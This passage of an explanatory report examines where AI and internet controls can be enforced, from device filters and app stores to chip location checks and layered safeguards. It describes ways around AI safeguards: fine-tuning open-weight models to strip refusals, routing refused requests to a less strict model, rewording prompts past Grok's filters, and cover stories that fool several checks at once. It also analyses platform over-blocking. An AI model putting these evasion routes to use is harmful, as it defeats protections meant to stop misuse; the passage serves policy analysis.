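A developer can make reporting a condition of access, but it then has to check whether customers comply. Russia's regulator tests internet providers by trying to open blocked sites through their networks. A developer could similarly ask a customer to show that former employees' accounts no longer work, or compare the customer's reports with warnings from the developer's own classifiers. That comparison would be harder when customers keep their own records, as Anthropic plans to allow.

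The most obvious losers are people who don't belong to an institution. Independent researchers find serious flaws, and volunteers maintain software that large companies depend on. They may need a powerful model as much as a bank does, but they have no IT department to manage their access or employer to vouch for them.

Anthropic and OpenAI let individuals apply for their lower tiers of security access, which answers part of this objection. Anthropic has also invited outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The researchers can test the public model's safeguards this way, but they don't get access to Mythos 5.

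A university or a software foundation could sponsor independent researchers and apply for access on their behalf. It would know more about them than the developer does, though less than an employer knows about its staff. It would also have to answer for people it doesn't pay, who work on their own computers, and it could punish them only by withdrawing its sponsorship.

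## Devices and models that run on them

A volunteer who looks for software flaws on her own computer decides what runs on it. A filter on that computer could read everything she types, but she can delete the filter.

### What software on a device can read

Encryption protects a message in transit between the device and the server. Before the message is encrypted, software with enough permissions can read it as plain text in the device's memory. Such software can also inspect files, images and messages that never cross a network. A VPN doesn't protect against this software, because it encrypts the text only after the software has had a chance to read it.

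Barnes and colleagues add that a filter on the device can still recognise a blocked site after it moves to a new address, whereas a network filter may not detect the move. Many browsers already check addresses against a shared list of dangerous sites before they load a page.

This is part of why Barnes and colleagues prefer to filter at the ends of a connection, whereas Hall and colleagues think device software serves national censors badly. The two judgements are compatible because Barnes and colleagues assume a user who wants the filter, as most people want a spam filter. A censor faces owners who would rather not have the filter and can switch to another device. The censor also needs a version of the software for every operating system, and phones have made that harder.

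### Green Dam

On 19 May 2009, China's industry ministry told computer makers that every new PC sold in the country after 1 July had to come with a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort. Its stated purpose was to protect children. *China's Green Dam*, by the internet filtering research project OpenNet Initiative, found that the filter also blocked political and religious material.

Green Dam compared web addresses with a blocklist, searched images for large areas of skin tone, and scanned text as people typed it. If it found a banned phrase, it could close the whole program, even a text editor such as Notepad. It had far more information than a border filter but made cruder errors. If someone had once opened epochtimes.com, the site of a newspaper critical of the Chinese government, typing "e" in the address bar could later make the browser suggest that address, and Green Dam would close the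 browser. After one update, the program stopped blocking the pornography that the OpenNet Initiative tested but went on blocking political and religious sites, which the researchers thought was probably a mistake. The only picture they saw it block was a photograph of a face in a news article.

Green Dam also made computers less safe. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009), in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, found in less than 12 hours of testing that any website a user visited could take control of the PC. The program copied each web address into a fixed amount of memory, and an overlong address spilled into adjacent memory, which an attacker could exploit to run other code. Blocklist updates arrived over an unencrypted connection, so an impostor might have been able to send a harmful one. The makers soon patched the first flaw, but Wolchok and colleagues took just over an hour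 to find another in the patched version.

Anyone with the administrator password could uninstall Green Dam. The OpenNet Initiative doubted that this gave parents much choice, since many people never change the software that comes with a computer. The program's makers reported that manufacturers had already put it on more than 53 million home PCs, but did not say how many households left it running.

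The government postponed the order indefinitely in June. In August the industry minister, Li Yizhong, said China would not force the program onto personal computers but would keep installing it in schools, internet cafes and other public places, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Minister* (2009). By October some of those places had removed it or never installed it, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* (2009).

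### South Korea's filter for teenagers

South Korea tried to deal with removal by involving parents. Since April 2015, mobile operators have had to give customers under 19 a way to block harmful content, and to make sure parents are told if the blocking stops working, for example because a teenager has deleted the app.

One of the most popular apps was Smart Sheriff, which an industry association called MOIBA built with about $2.7 million from the telecoms regulator. *Safer Without* (2017), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reports that researchers audited the app in 2015 and found 26 security flaws. A second audit found 12 of them still open in a new version. MOIBA then withdrew Smart Sheriff and released nearly the same program under the name Cyber Security Zone. Two years later, MOIBA had fixed only three of the 12 flaws.

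One remaining flaw let anyone who knew a child's phone number send the parents a false report that the child had installed a suspicious app. The software could also leak the child's date of birth and a parent's phone number. Citizen Lab counted at least 19 monitoring apps on Korean app stores and audited only MOIBA's, so others may have been safer. But both MOIBA's app and Green Dam had official backing and guaranteed users, so their makers had little commercial reason to fix flaws.

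China later got monitoring software onto many phones without a national order. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) describes an anti-fraud app that the public security ministry launched in 2021. The app warns users about suspected scams and can read their call logs. Installation was officially voluntary, but some local governments pressed residents and students to install it, and it became one of the country's ten most downloaded apps.

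### Russia's required apps

Russia has required phones, tablets and computers to come with domestic software since 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2025). In September 2025 it added Max, a state-backed messenger that also handles payments, digital identity and government services. The list of required apps is due to grow to 40 on 1 January 2027, according to Новиков's *На все смартфоны в России с 2027 года обяжут предустанавливать MAX* (2026), a report on the Russian news site KazanFirst.

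Installing Max doesn't block anything by itself. Russia has slowed down Telegram on its networks, and observers quoted by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) think the aim is to push people towards Max. Some security researchers suspect that the authorities can use Max to spy on its users.

Sources disagree on whether buyers can remove Max. The University of Helsinki's *A digital iron curtain?* says it cannot be uninstalled, while ateo.digital's *Mandatory preinstallation of MAX* says owners can usually remove or disable the required apps, depending on the device. Both may be right about different phones. Registering a Max account is voluntary, and an unused copy of the app gives the authorities less than an active one would.

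The phone's manufacturer can also refuse to cooperate. Russia can make internet providers install its filtering boxes, but it depends on Apple to change the iPhone's software. The Moscow Times' *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store* (2026) reports that Apple removed Max in June 2026 and cut off the app's notifications. In August, Russia's competition authority opened a case against Apple for failing to preinstall Max and RuStore, a Russian app store, though Apple had accepted a Russian search engine. The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens Antitrust Case Against Apple Over App Preinstallation Rules* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 4 billion roubles, about $50 million. That is small for Apple, which may help to explain why the threat hadn't worked.

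### Where to check a user's age

American lawmakers want to use the power of Apple and Google to identify users who are children, but they disagree about whether websites, app stores or operating systems should do it.

| Where the check happens | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Visitors to that site, on any device | Sites that ignore the law; visitors who use a VPN to appear to be elsewhere |
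| App store | Downloads and purchases through the store | Services opened in a browser; software from other sources |
| Operating system | Apps that request the user's age bracket from the device | False ages; shared devices; systems exempt from the law |

Many US states require pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and the Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025. Visitors may have to prove their age to each site separately, which spreads sensitive documents among many companies.

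Texas has since added a check at the app store. Apple and Google must place each new account holder in one of four age bands (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult), and a guardian with a linked account must approve each download or purchase a minor makes. The law took effect for Apple users on 4 June 2026, after an appeals court lifted a six-month block, and it exempts existing Apple accounts (Tech Times, *Texas App Store Age Verification Active*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined to suspend it in July (Stanciuc, *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*, 2026). In August the appeals court was still considering whether Texas can require the checks, and the result may depend on how it defines an app store (Sellers, *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, 2026).

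A single check at the app store saves people from showing documents to one site after another, but it is less precise. A 17-year-old in Texas needs a parent's approval to download a dictionary app, but can open a chatbot's website in a browser without passing the store's check.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, due to take effect in January 2027, places age assurance in the operating system. The company that provides the device's account asks the main user or a parent for an age bracket, and apps then receive that bracket, not a birth date or a document. This reveals less about the user than an identity check does, but it relies on the user or parent answering honestly.

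Lawmakers spent much of 2026 arguing about how far California's law should reach. In July they dropped a proposed extension that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considered a threat to privacy and free speech (Alajaji, 2026, *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law*). In August they passed AB 1856, which exempts Linux and other open-source software (TechSpot, *California exempts Linux and open-source software from new age verification law*). The bill had not reached the governor by the end of that month.

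The exemption deals with the difficulty of imposing age checks on open-source systems. Volunteers often write these systems and may run no accounts, and users can delete an age check from the code. But the bill exempts any organisation that distributes a qualifying open-source system or application. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that Microsoft and Google distribute such software and could try to claim the exemption for everything they make.

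### A closed model inside a locked device

AI models can also run on the device. Google's Gemini Nano, for example, runs on some Android phones through a system service. Apps send requests to that service and get back answers, but they don't normally handle the model's files.

A phone's maker keeps a good deal of control over a model built into the phone. It can check prompts and answers with a filter on the phone, limit which apps may use the model, and replace the model in a software update. The phone runs only system software that its maker has signed, so the owner can't easily switch the filter off. This is the exception Hall and colleagues allow for devices set up before sale.

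The maker still knows less than the operator of an API gateway. If prompts stay on the phone, the company can't compare them across accounts or notice when one person tries hundreds of versions of the same request. An owner who breaks the phone's protections might also copy the model's files and run them elsewhere. The stakes are fairly low so far, because a model small enough for a phone is much weaker than the best models in data centres.

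### An open-weight model on the user's own machine

The trained parameters of an open-weight model, its weights, are a long list of numbers, and free software can run them on any computer with enough memory. The controls that Anthropic applies to Fable at its gateway then have nowhere to operate:

- The user needs no account, so nobody can check an identity or a region, or ban anyone.
- The only limit on volume is the speed of the user's own hardware.
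- A classifier runs only if the user chooses to run it.
- Prompts leave no record with the developer.
- The developer can't withdraw the model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for the whole world within hours, but a developer can't delete copies from other people's disks.

In the notation used earlier, all of these requests fall in T \ C, the targets that go around the enforcement point.

Memory sets a practical limit. If a model has N parameters and the computer stores each one in b bits, the weights take up

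M = N × b / 8 bytes

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 4 gigabytes of memory and fits on an ordinary laptop. One with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, so it requires a server with several specialised chips. Most people who want to use the largest open-weight models therefore rent machines or pay a company to run the model for them. This involves a cloud host again, though the host may know only who is paying.

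### Safeguards inside the model

A developer can add safeguards to a model before publishing its weights. The most common is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals work against a casual user who runs the model unmodified. But someone who has the weights can train the model further, and a modest amount of training can remove most of the refusals while leaving the model's abilities largely intact.

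Researchers have tried to make refusals survive such training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined two of these methods and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. The researchers warned that the durability of such safeguards is easy to overestimate, because a defence that resists the attacks its designers tried may fail against a slightly different one.

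Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk threshold in both fields. OpenAI took this as support for releasing the weights. The test is more informative for a developer than a count of refusals, because it measures what an attacker could get from the model after removing them. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and outsiders may find better training methods after the release, when it is too late to change the decision.

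A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered models and did about as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

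This is the best evidence that a safeguard can last once the user controls the weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. The experiment also used small models, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its scientific knowledge.

Filtering training data is probably less suited to cybersecurity than to biology. A developer can remove papers about a particular pathogen and still have a good general model. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so removing that skill would ruin the model for ordinary programming. OpenAI and Anthropic can offer the skill to some customers and refuse it to others, but the developer of a published model has to give it to everyone or no one.

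A licence can forbid uses that the model's training does not prevent. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for instance, bans a list of harmful uses and withholds rights from people and companies based in the European Union. The licence therefore combines a use control with an identity control, but both depend on Meta discovering a breach and going to court. The threat of a lawsuit gives a large company reason to comply, but it will do little to deter a criminal who already plans to break the law. Some developers impose almost no conditions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use.

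### How far open-weight models trail

The developer of a closed model can keep a capability from the public only until an open-weight model has it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind.

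If the gap is six months, a capability that a developer restricts in April will be on people's own servers by about October. That delay may be long enough to help in cybersecurity, where defenders with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. It helps less in biology, because a vaccine or a better surveillance system may take years.

A gap of a few months can also be a large gap in ability. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every d months, an open-weight model that is g months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

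2^(g/d)

With a six-month gap and a doubling time of three months, the difference is a factor of four. An attacker with an open-weight model always has a weaker tool than a defender with the newest closed model. But the attacker's tool keeps improving, and the existence of a better model doesn't make a hospital that runs ten-year-old software any safer.

Averages also hide differences between tasks. On some tasks there may be no gap. Kimi K2.7, for example, could also identify the flaws in the Amazon report on Fable 5. Developers may tune their models to public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. A gateway can affect the size of the gap too. If rival developers train on a closed model's answers, as Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing, better detection at the gateway might slow them down.

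### Control through chips

Running a large model requires hardware, and few companies make the best chips. The United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and for years it normally refused them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case.

An export rule on the sale of new chips doesn't cover chips already in China or those that Chinese companies make, and smugglers can evade it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about where chips go after the first sale.

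Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want chips to report where they are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would as first drafted have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require a location check on exported AI chips. One method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
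2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time t that the exchange took.

The signal had to go there and back, so if c is the speed of light, the chip's distance from the server is at most

d = c × t / 2

Suppose a company says its chips are in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets a signed reply from one of them in 6 milliseconds. Light travels 1,800 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the chip is at most 900 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because network congestion also causes delays. The owner can make a chip seem farther away than it is but not closer, unless someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from a machine near the server.

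Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that can estimate a chip's location. An honest data centre operator might install it to keep track of equipment, but a smuggler wouldn't. A compulsory check would have to be built into the chip or its essential software, where the owner couldn't remove it.

That raises the same worry as Green Dam, but for more valuable machines. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a hidden way to track them or shut them down. Nvidia denied it and argued that any such mechanism would help hackers. The danger depends on what the mechanism can do. An attacker would gain little from a chip that only signs a random number, but could shut down a hospital's computers if the manufacturer can disable their chips remotely.

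Even an accurate location check doesn't reveal who is using the chip or what it is computing. A company in Shanghai can rent a machine in Malaysia over the internet, even if the machine's location has been verified correctly. The House of Representatives tried to close this gap with its bill on remote access.

Chip controls work best against projects that need thousands of chips, such as training a frontier model or serving millions of users. They may cause a country that can't buy 100,000 chips to fall behind in developing new models. But a criminal group needs only one server to run an existing model. The weights of the trillion-parameter model described above would fit on four H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each.

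## Online platforms and applications built on AI models

Most people use AI through a company's app or website rather than by loading a model's weights onto a rented server, and the company can refuse to serve them. Governments that want to control speech have long relied on companies that run online platforms, because these companies can read their users' messages and delete individual ones.

### How states make platforms censor for them

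China holds platforms responsible for what their users post. Citizen Lab's *Censored Commemoration* (2019) describes a system of "self-discipline", in which companies pay for the staff and software that censor their services. A company that censors too little risks a fine or the loss of its operating licence.

Any website that operates from China needs a licence, as Zhang and Sastry note, so every company that runs one has a licence it could lose. Real-name rules extend the threat of punishment to users, who know that the police can trace a post to them. In 2007, South Korea became the first country to impose such a rule on certain websites, but its Constitutional Court struck the rule down five years later.

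Companies face a real threat of penalties. *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, by Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, reports that the Chinese government fined the internet company Sina 5.1 million yuan and temporarily revoked some of its licences during a 2014 campaign against online pornography. Sina's share price also fell.

This kind of pressure works best on a company with staff or assets in the country. After X declined to appoint a legal representative in Brazil in 2024, a court ordered the whole service blocked, cutting off about 21 million users. A foreign company that wants to stay in a market may censor only there. LINE, a Japanese chat app, turned on its keyword filter only for accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers, using an identity control to decide who would face a use control.

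### Keyword lists inside chat apps

Researchers usually study a platform's censorship by posting material they expect it to block, so they find only what they thought to test. In 2015, Knockel and colleagues avoided this problem by reverse-engineering four Chinese apps for live video and chat. These apps did their filtering on the user's device, so the researchers could extract the complete blocklists, which contained 17,547 different keywords.

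YY, the largest of the four, had about 117 million monthly users. Its filter worked like this:

1. The app downloaded lists of keywords from YY's servers.
2. When someone typed a message, the app compared it with the lists before sending it.
3. If the message contained one of 20 words on the "Normal" list, the app replaced that word with asterisks. If it contained one of 13,482 entries on the "High" list, the app silently discarded the message.
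4. In both cases the app sent YY a report with the full message, the keyword, and the account numbers of the sender and the intended recipient.

YY could remove a single word from a message and record who wrote it, even when encryption prevented a border filter from reading the message. The company could also react quickly, and changed the High list 21 times between early February and mid-May 2015.

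The four apps, which belonged to three companies, censored similar subjects, such as Communist Party officials and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, but their lists contained very different words. To compare two lists A and B, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of keywords on both lists by the number on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Most pairs of keyword lists from different companies scored close to zero. A low score can be misleading when one list is much longer than the other. The app GuaGua had only 58 keywords, so even if all of them were on YY's High list, the index would be about 0.4%. The researchers therefore also calculated what share of each list appeared on the other and took the larger figure. Lists from different companies still had little in common, except that GuaGua's was an almost exact copy of a list from about 2004 that Sina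 had used in an older chat program. GuaGua's founders had previously worked on Sina's chat software.

If the government had given every company the same list, the overlap would have been much greater. Knockel and colleagues conclude that officials gave general directions and left companies to work out the details. India's internet providers also block different sites from one another, even though the orders they receive name the sites.

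### Why liability leads to overblocking

Chinese rules forbid "disrupting social order and stability" without defining the phrase. A company can't be sure which messages will get it into trouble, so it has reason to block anything doubtful. Hall and colleagues observe that a service may much prefer turning away some content or users to facing a shutdown or a lawsuit.

The decision rule for Anthropic's safety margin can express this. Its threshold, B / (B + H), weighs the cost of refusing a legitimate user against the harm that a refusal prevents. A platform that considers only its own interests will use different quantities. Let b be what the platform loses by refusing a legitimate user, and L the penalty it expects if it lets something harmful through. It will refuse when

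p > b / (b + L)

A platform earns almost nothing from one chat message, so b is tiny and even a modest expected fine brings the threshold close to zero. The platform blocks more than it should whenever L/b is larger than H/B.

Some of the rules in the four apps were crude. If a message in the app 9158 contained six or more English letters, the app replaced all of them with asterisks. The company was probably trying to stop people from posting web addresses, but the rule made it impossible to chat in English. YY added the titles of Chinese Christian songs to its Normal list in April 2015 and removed them a week later. Companies also used the filters for their own purposes. Three of the four lists included references to competing video services.

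Gary King, a political scientist, and colleagues compared censored and uncensored posts on 1,382 Chinese sites. They argued that censors mainly removed posts that could encourage collective action, such as protests, and often left harsh criticism of leaders online. Knockel and colleagues doubt that this holds for chat apps, whose keyword lists included leaders' names and insulting terms for the Party. Neither study gives an overblocking rate like the 13% that researchers estimated for the Great Firewall's DNS filter. A keyword list alone can't be used to calculate one, because it doesn't show how many ordinary messages the filter stopped.

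Zhang and Sastry point out that users who know a platform filters messages, but don't know which words trigger the filter, may add to its effect by avoiding any subject that seems remotely controversial.

### App stores and Russia's VPN ban

An app store is a second enforcement point in front of the platform. If a government can't make a foreign news site or VPN company cooperate, it can ask Apple or Google to stop distributing the app.

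Apple has resisted Russia's demand to preinstall the state-backed messenger Max, but it has been more willing to remove apps. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026) cites Apple's transparency reports, which show that Apple removed seven apps from its Russian store at the request of the regulator Roskomnadzor in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024. The 2024 removals included about 98 VPNs, the app of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty, and an app from Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation that picked a random opposition candidate for voters who wanted to oppose Vladimir Putin. Apple said it might have to close its Russian store if it disobeyed local law.

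The removals were hard to follow as they happened. Russian authorities acknowledged 25 VPN removals in the summer of 2024, while researchers counted nearly 60 more that Apple made without announcing them, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple removes nearly 60 additional VPNs from its Russian App Store* (2024).

An app store can remove an app in one country and leave it available elsewhere, which is more precise than a leaked route or a forged DNS answer. But removal applies to the whole app and mainly affects new users. www1.ru's *Apple removes dozens of blocking bypass apps from Russian App Store* (2026) reported that when Apple hid more than two dozen VPN apps in March 2026, installed copies kept working and similar apps were still available on Google Play. Without updates, though, an installed VPN may stop working once the censor learns to recognise it.

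### What an AI application knows

An application built on another company's model receives the user's request, adds its own instructions and any documents the model needs, and sends all of this to the model's developer. It can refuse a request before the developer receives it, or withhold the model's answer from the user.

| Type of service | What it may know that the developer doesn't | What it can't see |
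|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | The whole project, its history, and whether the user has permission to change it | What the same person asks a separate chatbot |
| Chatbot or tutor built on another company's model | The user's age, earlier conversations and current task | The same person's account with a competitor |
| Service that routes requests among models | Which models the user has tried, and which refused | Requests sent straight to a developer |
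| Model marketplace | Who published a model, and which accounts downloaded it | What people do with the model after downloading it |
| App store | The user's payment details, installed apps and, in some places, age band | What the user types into an app |

A coding tool can help establish whether a user has permission to test a system, which OpenAI and Anthropic find hard to determine. If the hospital's security engineer works on the records software through a tool connected to the hospital's private code, the engineer's right to edit that code is decent evidence of permission. The evidence is much weaker for open-source software, because anyone can copy the code into a project of their own.

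A tutoring app may know that a user is 12 and working on a chemistry assignment, while the model's developer might receive only the chemistry question. Some apps have to ask about age anyway. Since November 2025, Apple has required apps that distribute creators' content to use a verified or declared age to keep children away from material above the app's age rating, according to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*. Declared ages are as unreliable in apps as they are in the operating system.

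#### Services that route requests

A service that offers several developers' models is well placed to notice when someone splits a forbidden task between Claude and ChatGPT, because both halves pass through its servers. But it may not check for this. Many customers choose such a service for convenience or privacy, and a service that doesn't store prompts can't compare them later.

Routing can also undo a refusal. OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one account, lets them list a second model to try if the first is unavailable or declines a request because of content moderation. Programmers mostly want this so that their products don't fail when a classifier wrongly flags a request. But when one developer has rightly blocked a request, the same setting passes it to whichever model on the list is least strict.

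#### Marketplaces for models

A marketplace can intervene most effectively before users download a model. It can inspect a model's description and sample outputs, and remove models made for an obviously harmful purpose. In May 2025 Civitai, a marketplace for image-generating models, banned models and images that depict real people. Its card payment processors had pressed it to tighten its rules. The ban also covered flattering or satirical pictures of public figures, and it couldn't affect copies that people had already saved.

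#### Banning one user or a whole application

Suppose a user repeatedly asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, and the chatbot runs on OpenAI's model. OpenAI can detect the requests, but they arrive under the same API key as those of the chatbot's other users. Since 2025 OpenAI has let applications attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stands for one user without revealing a name. OpenAI can then block that user without cutting off everyone else who uses the application.

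This works only if the application assigns the codes honestly and makes it hard to open new accounts. Two applications will also normally give the same person different codes. Someone banned from one chatbot can therefore move to another that uses the same model, and OpenAI may have no simple way to recognize them.

#### Restrictions built into the model

An application can also pass on censorship that its maker never chose. Edelson warns that language models trained under Chinese rules may give selective, officially approved accounts instead of openly refusing to answer. If a company elsewhere builds a study aid on such a model, its users may not realise that something is missing, whereas YY's users might notice that a message had vanished.

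### Who is responsible for what

OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms make the company that builds an application responsible for what its users do with the model. Both companies' usage policies also apply to those users. Anthropic adds requirements for some products. For example, a company that uses Claude to give consumers legal or medical advice must have a qualified professional review the output and disclose that AI was involved. Anthropic doesn't allow children to use its own chatbot, but other companies may build products for children on its models if they add safeguards such as age checks and content filters.

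App stores similarly pass responsibility on to app makers. Apple said in a statement published in 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* that app makers must have a way to filter objectionable material from users or risk removal. An AI application may therefore have to satisfy both the model developer's rules and the store's.

The European Union's AI Act assigns each company legal duties based on its role. Suppose OpenAI supplies a model, a software firm uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool.

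- OpenAI is the provider of a general-purpose model. It has to document the model and tell the software firm what it can and can't do. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", OpenAI must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.
- The software firm is the provider of an AI system. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the firm has to manage the tool's risks, test its accuracy, and design it so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it.
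- The employer is the deployer. It has to follow the firm's instructions, appoint someone competent to oversee the tool, and monitor how it works.

The rules for high-risk systems take effect later than those for general-purpose models. The rules for ordinary chatbots are much lighter, and mainly require that people know they are talking to a machine. Roles can also change. An employer that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves.

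These rules treat AI mainly as a product that should be safe for the people it affects. They don't generally require an application to verify its users' identities or to warn the model's developer about suspicious users. A developer that wants either has to put it in the contract.

### Apple's threat to remove Grok

Apple used its control of the App Store to press xAI to change Grok in January 2026, while Indonesia and Malaysia were blocking Grok over sexualised images of real people. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) describes a letter that Apple sent to three US senators and NBC News obtained. Apple had found that both X and Grok broke its rules, and it demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first changes to Grok as inadequate and warned that it would remove the app without further changes. It approved a later version.

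Apple's threat had an advantage over the network blocks, because people could keep using Grok for other purposes while the companies negotiated. It's hard to tell how much the threat achieved. MacRumors credits Apple with instigating the changes, but its report relies on what Apple told senators who had urged it to remove the app, and xAI was also under pressure from several governments at the time. In April, after the changes, NBC News found that Grok would still produce similar images for some users who reworded their prompts. X said it had prompt filters and monitored attempts to evade them.

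Even if Apple had carried out its threat, iPhone owners could have opened Grok's website in a browser.

#### Apps that change after review

Apple could hardly overlook an app as famous as Grok. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, looked for less famous ones by searching Apple's App Store and Google Play for words such as "nudify" and testing the results on AI-generated pictures of women. Its January 2026 report, *Broken Promises*, identifies 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress the women or put them in minimal clothing. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of them, and Google removed 31.

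Some of the companies behind these apps may not have intended this use. The Polish maker of a dress-up app said its product should not behave that way and released an Android version with stronger checks on the uploaded pictures and the results. Apple and Google could only have removed the whole app or pressed its maker to fix it.

Other app makers deceived the reviewers. In November, Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) reported that researchers had found a network of more than 400 apps and websites. The apps looked like harmless tools and revealed a deepfake feature only after installation. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) describes a related trick, in which the maker adds the feature in an update after the app passes review. Apple removed 19 of the network's apps, according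 to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

These apps belong to (T ∩ C) \ F, the targets that pass through an enforcement point unrecognised. Apple tightened its rules in October to ban disguised nudify apps explicitly, but Sherman (2026) points out in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that the old rules already prohibited them. A clearer rule won't help a reviewer who sees only a photo editor. Apple would have to test apps again later, as an ordinary customer. An AI app's behaviour can also change on its maker's servers without any update to the app.

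### What platforms stand to lose

Sherman, a campaigner who wants state attorneys general to act against both stores, argues that Apple and Google tolerate these apps because they profit from them. The apps in the January investigation had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, and the stores take up to 30%, so their share was at most about $35 million. Only part of that came from undressing people, because the apps also do other things, such as making dance videos. Sherman cites a much larger figure, $3.9 billion, but it includes Grok as a nudify app. If the smaller figure is closer, the fees matter little to companies as large as Apple and Google, and a bigger reason they tolerate the apps may be that checking huge numbers of apps properly is expensive.

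In the formula above, L is zero for a platform that earns money from each use and faces no penalty. The threshold b / (b + L) is then 1, so the platform never has a financial reason to refuse anyone, however suspicious the request. This applies to an AI application that charges by the request, or a routing service that takes a percentage of what its customers spend, if no law or contract holds it responsible.

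Apple removed 171 apps in Russia in a year when it believed its whole Russian store was at risk. It removed many nudify apps only after outsiders had identified them, although it says it also rejects such apps on its own initiative. Liability probably explains some of the difference, but Roskomnadzor also tells Apple which apps to remove, whereas Apple has to find disguised nudify apps itself.

American officials are now trying to increase L. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 apps, arguing that California law forbids companies from supporting services that create deepfake pornography. Apple removed three of the eight in its store and told the makers of four others to fix violations. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which owns xAI, over sexualised images on Grok.

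A large penalty for every mistake could push companies that build AI applications to behave like YY and 9158. A company that risks a lawsuit over one harmful answer from its health chatbot may stop the chatbot from discussing medicine doses at all, even with nurses. The same can happen without any law if a developer threatens to cut off a whole application because of one user. A company that could lose its only model overnight has good reason to refuse every doubtful request. If the developer can instead ban the single user behind a safety identifier, the company risks losing only that customer and can be more helpful to the others.

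## What several layers achieve together, and where blocked users go

A request to a chatbot built on OpenAI's model may have to pass three checks in series: the chatbot's own filter, OpenAI's classifiers, and the model's training to refuse. Someone who gives up on that chatbot can try a different one, another developer's model, or an open-weight model on a rented server. These routes are parallel, so the user needs only one of them to work.

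### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a route has three checks, and each misses 20% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate ones. Suppose also that the checks are independent, so that a request that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The chance that a harmful request gets through all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. A legitimate request has to pass all three as well, and the chance that at least one of them blocks it is

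1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 0.059

or 5.9%. Compared with a single check, three checks let through a twenty-fifth as many harmful requests and wrongly block nearly three times as many legitimate ones.

That result depends heavily on the checks failing independently. If all three fail on the same requests, together they still miss 20%. Real layers are partly independent. A good cover story might get past a chatbot's filter, a developer's classifier and the model itself, because all three evaluate the same text. An identity check uses different evidence, so it is less likely to fail on the same requests as a classifier. A criminal with a rented account gets past the identity check, but the classifier can still block a request for an exploit.

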